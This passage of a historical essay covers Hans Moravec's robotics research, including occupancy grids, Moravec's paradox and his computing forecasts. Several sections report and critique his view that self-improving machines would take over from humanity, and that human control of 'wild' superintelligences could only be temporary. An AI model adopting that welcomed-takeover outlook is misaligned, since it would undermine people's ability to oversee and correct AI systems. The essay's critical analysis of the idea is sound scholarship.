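The second reading comes from the west. Its beam passes through A and B, giving them "empty" values of 0.8 and 0.6, and its echo comes from C's distance. This reduces the first reading's values for A and B to 0.08 and 0.32, so C's share of the first arc rises to 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. The second arc crosses C and the cells north and south of it, with values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 from north to south. The first beam passed through the southern cell and gave it an "empty" value of 0.5, which halves its 0.4 to 0.2. C's share of the second arc is then 0.8/1.4, or 0.57.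 Combining the two shares gives C an "occupied" value of 0.5 + 0.57 − 0.5 × 0.57, or 0.79.

A third, mistaken reading passes through C and gives it an "empty" value of 0.4, leaving the other cells as they were.

| Readings used | C's "empty" value | C's "occupied" value | C in the final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.79 | +0.79 |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.65 | +0.65 |

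The final map keeps the larger value, with a minus sign if that value means "empty". The bad reading weakens the evidence for the object without erasing it.

Neptune carried a ring of 24 sensors, spaced so that neighbouring beams overlapped by half. Moravec found that readings from six stops, 144 in all, were just enough for a good map of 32 by 32 cells covering a ten-metre square. So few readings could fill 1,024 cells because most of the cells were empty or unknown. The useful information was the position of the boundary around the open space, which Moravec estimated to be about 4 × 32, or 128, cells long.

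The resulting program drove Neptune the length of the cluttered laboratory, about nine metres, using less than a minute of computer time. Elfes also tested it outdoors on a larger vehicle, the Terregator, which travelled about 15 metres among trees. Martin and Moravec (1996), in *Robot Evidence Grids*, recalled that the Cart's approach was still unreliable at crossing a room after ten years of development, while the first grid program "succeeded every time". They credited the grid, because the older programs fixed early on which features counted as real, so a few bad matches could ruin the rest, whereas later readings could outweigh an error in the grid. The improvement did not require a faster computer, but the sensor had also changed, from stereo vision, which has to calculate distance, to sonar, which measures it directly.

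The method did not work well with smooth walls, which reflect sound as a mirror reflects light. The echo returns late or never, so the map shows open space where there is a wall. More readings do not help when most of them are wrong in the same way, so the program failed in the hallway outside the laboratory. The group later had a computer adjust the assumptions about the sensor until the map of a corridor matched one measured by hand. This took several days on a workstation and produced a map good enough for most navigation.

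### The later Bayesian rule

Elfes (1989), in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, replaced the two values with a single probability that the cell is occupied, starting at 0.5. Bayes' rule updates it after each reading. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is empty:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{occupied})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{empty})}$$

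Suppose the first two readings in the example are each twice as likely if C is occupied as if it is empty, and the third is half as likely. C's odds of being occupied go from 1 to 2, then to 4, then back to 2, so its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.8 and 0.67. Unlike in the 1985 rule, clearing A and B does not affect C. A single probability cannot distinguish a cell that no beam has reached from one with equally strong evidence for and against being occupied, since both are at 0.5.

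The new rule has a clear justification in probability theory and makes it easy to combine sensors. Elfes and Matthies used it to merge sonar with stereo vision, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The rule assumes that errors in different readings are independent, but with a smooth wall they are not. Martin and Moravec saw no significant difference in performance between the old and new rules.

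### Brooks's case against maps

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought robots should mostly do without such maps. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he argued that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He concluded that a robot needs to sense the world often instead of building a copy of it, a slow and error-prone process. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which linked sensors almost directly to motors. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using a few small onboard processors. If such robots could be extended to harder tasks, moving about would need far less computing than Moravec supposed.

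Martin and Moravec agreed that fast reflexes make a robot less sensitive to momentary errors, and that programs that turn sensor data into lines and surfaces too early are brittle. But they argued that a robot without a map has no wider view of where it is, so an unlucky arrangement of objects can trap it or send it round in circles. This is a good argument for a map if the robot must reach a distant goal through clutter, but a weak one if it only has to keep walking. The two approaches can be combined. Elfes's mapping system included a "guardian" routine that stopped the robot whenever the sonar detected something too close, whatever the map showed.

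### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for computers than tests of reasoning. Moravec came to it gradually. In 1977 he wrote that computers had been most disappointing at the tasks "that humans do most naturally", such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, and he blamed slow machines for this.

In 1983 Moravec added an evolutionary explanation. People learned most intellectual skills over a few thousand years, but evolution refined instinctive skills for hundreds of millions of years. The instinctive skills also occupy large and apparently efficient parts of the brain. He concluded that they are "fundamentally much harder".

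His 1985 essay *Robots That Rove*, which the Mobile Robot Laboratory included in its annual report, uses arithmetic to show what efficiency means here. An average computer could add a million numbers a second. Moravec calculated that if neurons were wired as efficient adding circuits, one hundred-millionth of the brain could add a thousand numbers a second, and the whole brain could add 100,000 times faster than the computer. People are slow at sums because their brains are not organized for them, so even a small computer can add faster than a person. To see as well as a person, however, a computer has to match a large part of the brain at the task that part does best.

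Moravec's best-known wording of the problem is in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

The early history of robotics supports Moravec. By 1965 researchers had programs that played games and solved mathematical problems. When they then connected cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers, the resulting machines could only sometimes find and pick up a block on a dark table.

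The age of a skill is a poor guide to its difficulty. Turning towards light is older than the eye, yet a photocell and a motor can do it. The amount of neural machinery a skill uses is a better guide, but the laboratory's results complicate that too. Neptune could cross a cluttered room using sonar and very little computing, because the task needed only a rough map, not full vision. Pluto had trouble moving because of its choice of wheels.

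The choice of tasks partly explains why computers seemed better at reasoning than at seeing and moving. A chess program receives the position as symbols, so it does not have to see the board. Chess and algebra also have explicit rules, while other intellectual work, such as translation, was too hard for the computers of the 1980s. Some physical tasks were easy to automate. Moravec pointed out that factory arms worked well because conditions were nearly identical every time. The paradox is strongest for perception and movement in varied surroundings, and weaker as a general rule about mind and body.

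Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, offered a different explanation in *The Society of Mind* (1986), that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Programmers could write down the rules of algebra but not how they recognized a chair. This explanation fits the 1980s well, when researchers wrote such programs by hand, and their lack of awareness would have been an obstacle even on a much faster computer.

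Scarce training data cannot explain the original pattern, because the Cart and FIDO did not learn from large collections of examples. It is a more plausible explanation today, because language models learn from an enormous written record of human reasoning, and no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do. But pictures are plentiful, so scarce data explains the difficulty of moving better than the difficulty of seeing. Common-sense reasoning, which Moravec grouped with seeing in 1977, has become much easier for computers, at least in writing.

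Movement has improved too. Two-legged robots now walk, climb stairs and carry objects, so "impossible" is no longer right. But a robot that repeats one task in a known setting has not shown that it can cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects, as a one-year-old does.

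## What did Moravec expect of faster machines, and what happened?

Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence, take over their own design and surpass people, and he thought this would be good. His first date for the necessary computing power was much too early. The dates he gave from 1988 onwards were close to right or too late, but the robots he expected to run on that power have been slower to arrive.

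### Machines as engineers

In his 1977 essay, Moravec supposed that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and that 15 more years of falling prices would make them as cheap as pocket calculators. They would cost less than people to produce and maintain, and work tirelessly. Above all, they could work as programmers and engineers, so each generation would improve the hardware and software of the next. He saw no reason for this to stop at the human level. People would be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made".

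Moravec expected the change to go fastest in space, where keeping people alive is expensive. In his 1978 essay, he compared the Apollo landings, which cost $40 billion, with the robotic Viking landers on Mars, which cost $1 billion. He argued that robot factories in the asteroids could build more robots, and that the number of robots would grow exponentially as long as the factories built them faster than old ones wore out. Communities with more machines per person would expand faster, so the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He expected the universe to go to "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes".

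In *Mind Children*, Moravec called this a genetic takeover and wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job." He argued that culture had always depended on human bodies, but that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could pass it directly to the next generation of machines.

Moravec (1989) also described a route to such machines in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. He expected general-purpose robots to work in factories by about 2000 and later in homes. They would learn from internal signals of success and trouble, so an owner could correct a robot that vacuumed an occupied room by saying "bad!" By about 2020 they would rehearse actions in a simulator of the everyday world before trying them. By 2030 they would acquire reasoning programs that the AI industry had developed separately.

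### Moving a mind into a computer

Moravec proposed that people keep up with machines by moving their minds out of their brains. He rejected genetic engineering because it would only produce "robots out of proteins", and protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures.

In the 1977 version, a surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and measures a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that simulates the clump and runs it on a nearby computer. Fine wires give the simulation the same inputs as the neurons. The surgeon then installs relays that can switch the rest of the brain from the neurons to the simulation, and the patient presses a button to compare the two. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the neurons. The surgeon repeats this until it has replaced the whole brain.

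The patient could then think a thousand times faster, store backup copies or travel to the Moon by radio. Two copies could live separately and later merge their memories. Moravec expected people to exchange so many memories and skills that individuals would gradually dissolve into a "community mind", which might also include whales and elephants.

The button is a weaker test than it seems. If the simulation is accurate, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient will report no difference whether or not any experience has been lost. The philosopher John Searle made this point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), imagining a patient whose consciousness shrinks during such an operation while outward behaviour stays the same. The physicist Roger Penrose attacked the premise that all thinking is computation. Reviewing *Mind Children* in the New York Review of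 Books in 1990, he argued that anyone who accepts this premise seems forced to accept that computers will one day surpass people in everything.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, held that whether a machine has a mind should be judged by what it does, not by what it is made of. A brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope. This is a reasonable rule for judging intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether a patient would survive having their mind transferred to a machine, because Moravec allowed that the same procedure could produce a thousand copies, all with an equal claim to be the original.

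### Why he welcomed the machines

Moravec argued that people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible. He thought machines would probably preserve the information in human minds and genes, and could recreate a human community if they had a reason to.

He also called attempts to slow the growth of culture "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". He thought that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would lose to Soviet arms or to its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually destroy it.

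The point about competition is a reason for countries to act together, but it doesn't show whether the result would be good. The point about disasters is a reason not to stop forever, but a much weaker reason not to wait, because a civilization that spent a century learning to build such machines safely would face asteroid risk for only that century. Building the machines would also save humanity only if the machines that replace people count as humanity.

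Several critics rejected that last step. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, written around 1992, Fernhout described spending nine months as a visitor to Moravec's laboratory in 1986. A staff researcher there told him that intelligent robots would make people obsolete in about fifty years. Fernhout was scared because the researcher thought this was good and was working hard to bring it about. According to *Superhumanism*, Platt's (1995) interview with Moravec for *Wired*, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

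Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But he expected machines from space to push people aside, which children do not normally do to their parents. He said the takeover would be "swift and painless" and that the machines would remember people as their ancestors and might even recreate them in simulation. He assumed that the machines would keep many human values because people had written their first programs. His own theory gives a reason to doubt this, because if competition eliminates people for slowing a community's growth, it should also eliminate any concern for people that slows growth.

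### How much control did he expect?

Moravec thought people could control intelligent machines only temporarily. In the 1970s he described no method of control and thought that even benevolent machines would displace people, because the two would compete for the same place in the world. By 1995 he had a rough plan. People would write laws into the programs of robot-run companies, including a duty to pay taxes to support everyone else. Other companies would suppress any that broke the rules, and antitrust clauses would break up those that grew too large.

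Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied. He said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He added that the plan could fail if a company went bankrupt and left a robot research station running in space, because nobody would supervise it and its machines would evolve freely.

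In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to protect them "for a while", from "wild" ones beyond human constraints. He thought the future belonged to the wild ones. He called for planning and "diligent maintenance" of the tame ones, but only to secure humanity a comfortable retirement before it faded away.

### Scoring the forecasts

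Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power twice. In 1976 he put human equivalence at about a million PDP-10s, or roughly 1 million MIPS. For *Mind Children* he started from the retina, which sends the brain about a million results ten times a second. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result:

$$10^6\times10\times100=10^9\ \text{instructions per second}=1{,}000\ \text{MIPS}$$

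The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave an estimate of 10 million MIPS for the brain. In the 1998 paper he used volume alone and got 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured it, so the agreement proves little. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that the final result of a computation matters,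 not the number of switching events inside it.

A hundredfold error delays the forecast date by only about seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by about ten if it doubles every 18 months.

The table compares the forecasts with what the same money bought. The 1986 figures are based on the Sun-3 workstation, which cost about 10,000 dollars and ran at 1 MIPS, and the Cray-2 supercomputer, which cost at least 10 million dollars and ran at about 1,000 MIPS. The 2025 figures are based on Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for 999 dollars and performs about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second.

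| Forecast | MIPS needed | Predicted price and date | Same money in 1986 (MIPS) | First met | Same money in 2025 (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 memo | 1 million | 1 million dollars, 1986 | 100 | By 2004 | 56 billion |
| *Mind Children* | 10 million | 10 million dollars, before 2010 | 1,000 | By 2004 | 560 billion |
| *Mind Children* | 10 million | 1,000 dollars, by 2030 | 0.1 | 2020 | 56 million |
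| 1998 paper | 100 million | 1,000 dollars, 2020s | 0.1 | By 2020, in low-precision arithmetic | 56 million |

The 2004 date comes from Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, creating a cluster that performed more than 10 trillion operations a second. A million dollars' worth of that cluster exceeds the 1976 requirement. In 2020 Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console performed about 12 trillion operations a second and cost 499 dollars, ten years ahead of the forecast in *Mind Children*.

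These comparisons count one arithmetic operation as one instruction, as Moravec did for the cluster. They favor graphics processors, which reach such speeds only when doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, and they include the price of the card but not the rest of the computer. The RTX 5080 exceeds 100 trillion operations a second only in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs commonly use, and by that measure Nvidia's 699-dollar RTX 3080 had already done so in 2020. Even so, the 1998 forecast was about right.

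The 1976 forecast was off by a factor of 10,000 for 1986, and was about 18 years early. Part of the error came from Moravec's starting assumption that 1,000 dollars already bought a machine nearly as powerful as a KA-10. In the 1998 paper he wrote that 1 MIPS cost 1,000 dollars in 1990. The two prices are dated 14 years apart, though they are not strictly comparable, since the first was a bulk price for parts and the second was the price of a whole computer.

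Moravec told Platt that he had been overoptimistic in the 1970s. In 2004 he described the original forecast more favorably, recalling an effort on the scale of Apollo that would have cost a few billion dollars. However, he had put the cost at a million dollars in both the 1976 memo and the 1977 essay.

His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In 2000 he expected that by about 2010 there would be human-sized "universal robots" that could do almost any simple chore with 5,000 MIPS of computing power. By 2010 ordinary personal computers had far more power than that, but nobody sold such a robot. He correctly predicted that small robot vacuum cleaners would find a mass market. He was also nearly right that impressive reasoning ability would be on sale by 2030, but it arrived before the capable robots he expected to use it.

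### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1998 Moravec argued that AI had made little progress, even though computers had improved so much, because AI researchers had not been using the better computers. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew about 100,000-fold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

Researchers used the falling price of computing to buy cheaper machines, and more of them. Around 1960 they worked on IBM 704s, among the largest computers in the world. In the 1970s they used ageing PDP-10s, in the early 1980s $100,000 VAXes, and then $10,000 Sun-3 workstations. By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the power of researchers' machines began to rise. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years programs began to recognize continuous speech, and robots drove across the country.

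In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked exactly what Moravec meant by this explanation. He argued that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, funders could have sped it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the best computer available to anyone, Moravec needed to show what that was. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought knowledge was what was lacking.

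Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for serious supercomputers, and that the cheaper substitutes had been disappointing. In 1992 he tried to run his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

He also worked through Hanson's proposal, assuming that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, that human equivalence takes 100 million MIPS, and that power per dollar doubles every year. On those assumptions, each researcher would have enough power in year 20. If funders fired seven-eighths of them and gave each of the rest eight times as much computing, those who remained would have enough in year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer costing 10 million dollars a year, they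 would have enough in year 14. But Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and he admitted that with a sudden large increase in computing "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

The stall doesn't excuse the 1976 forecast, which was about what a million dollars would buy, not what AI laboratories owned. It helps the raw-power argument, because thirty years of poor results are weak evidence against fast machines if few researchers had them. But it doesn't show that speed would have been enough. Knowledge, funding and methods also improved after 1990, and in the 1980s Moravec's own laboratory had made a robot cross a room reliably by changing its map and its sensors, without a faster computer. Universal robots still didn't exist in 2010, when the necessary computing power was cheap, and this is evidence that something else was missing.

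### Power spent on learning

In the 1970s Moravec expected faster machines to run brute-force programs that people already knew how to write, and to help people write better ones. Developers of modern AI systems instead use enormous amounts of computing for training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers to fit examples. Nobody writes down the rules the program ends up using, and people in 1976 could not have run it just by waiting longer for the answer.

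By 1998, Moravec had moved a long way towards favoring learning over hand-tuning. He wrote that hand-made programs worked best on 1 MIPS computers, but that programs at 100 MIPS had too many settings for people to adjust, and learning did it better. One of his examples was Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by Carnegie Mellon volunteers. He predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training examples and copy the results into many robots. Companies now do something similar when they train a model once and distribute it to millions of users.

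Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar lesson from the field's history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that kept improving as computing power grew later outperformed those programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. His claim is narrower than Moravec's 1976 claim because it applies only to methods that can use more computing power.

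In *The Compute Theory of Everything*, Albanie (2025) credited Moravec with the idea and described coming to believe it. Albanie, a computer vision researcher at Oxford, had spent months designing specialized network structures. In early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its developers had used far more computing to train it. The story supports Sutton's version best, since the winning system used its extra power to learn.

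Better methods have mattered a great deal too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Growth in computing contributed even more over the same period.

The effects of faster machines and better methods are hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so a researcher with a small computer could have tried it and seen little benefit. This is a stronger reason for wanting fast machines than the one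 Moravec gave in 1976.

Machines have also begun to help with engineering, as Moravec expected. Albanie described senior engineers who openly doubted AI systems in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 they were quietly using these systems in their daily work, though they still said that AI could not do what they did.
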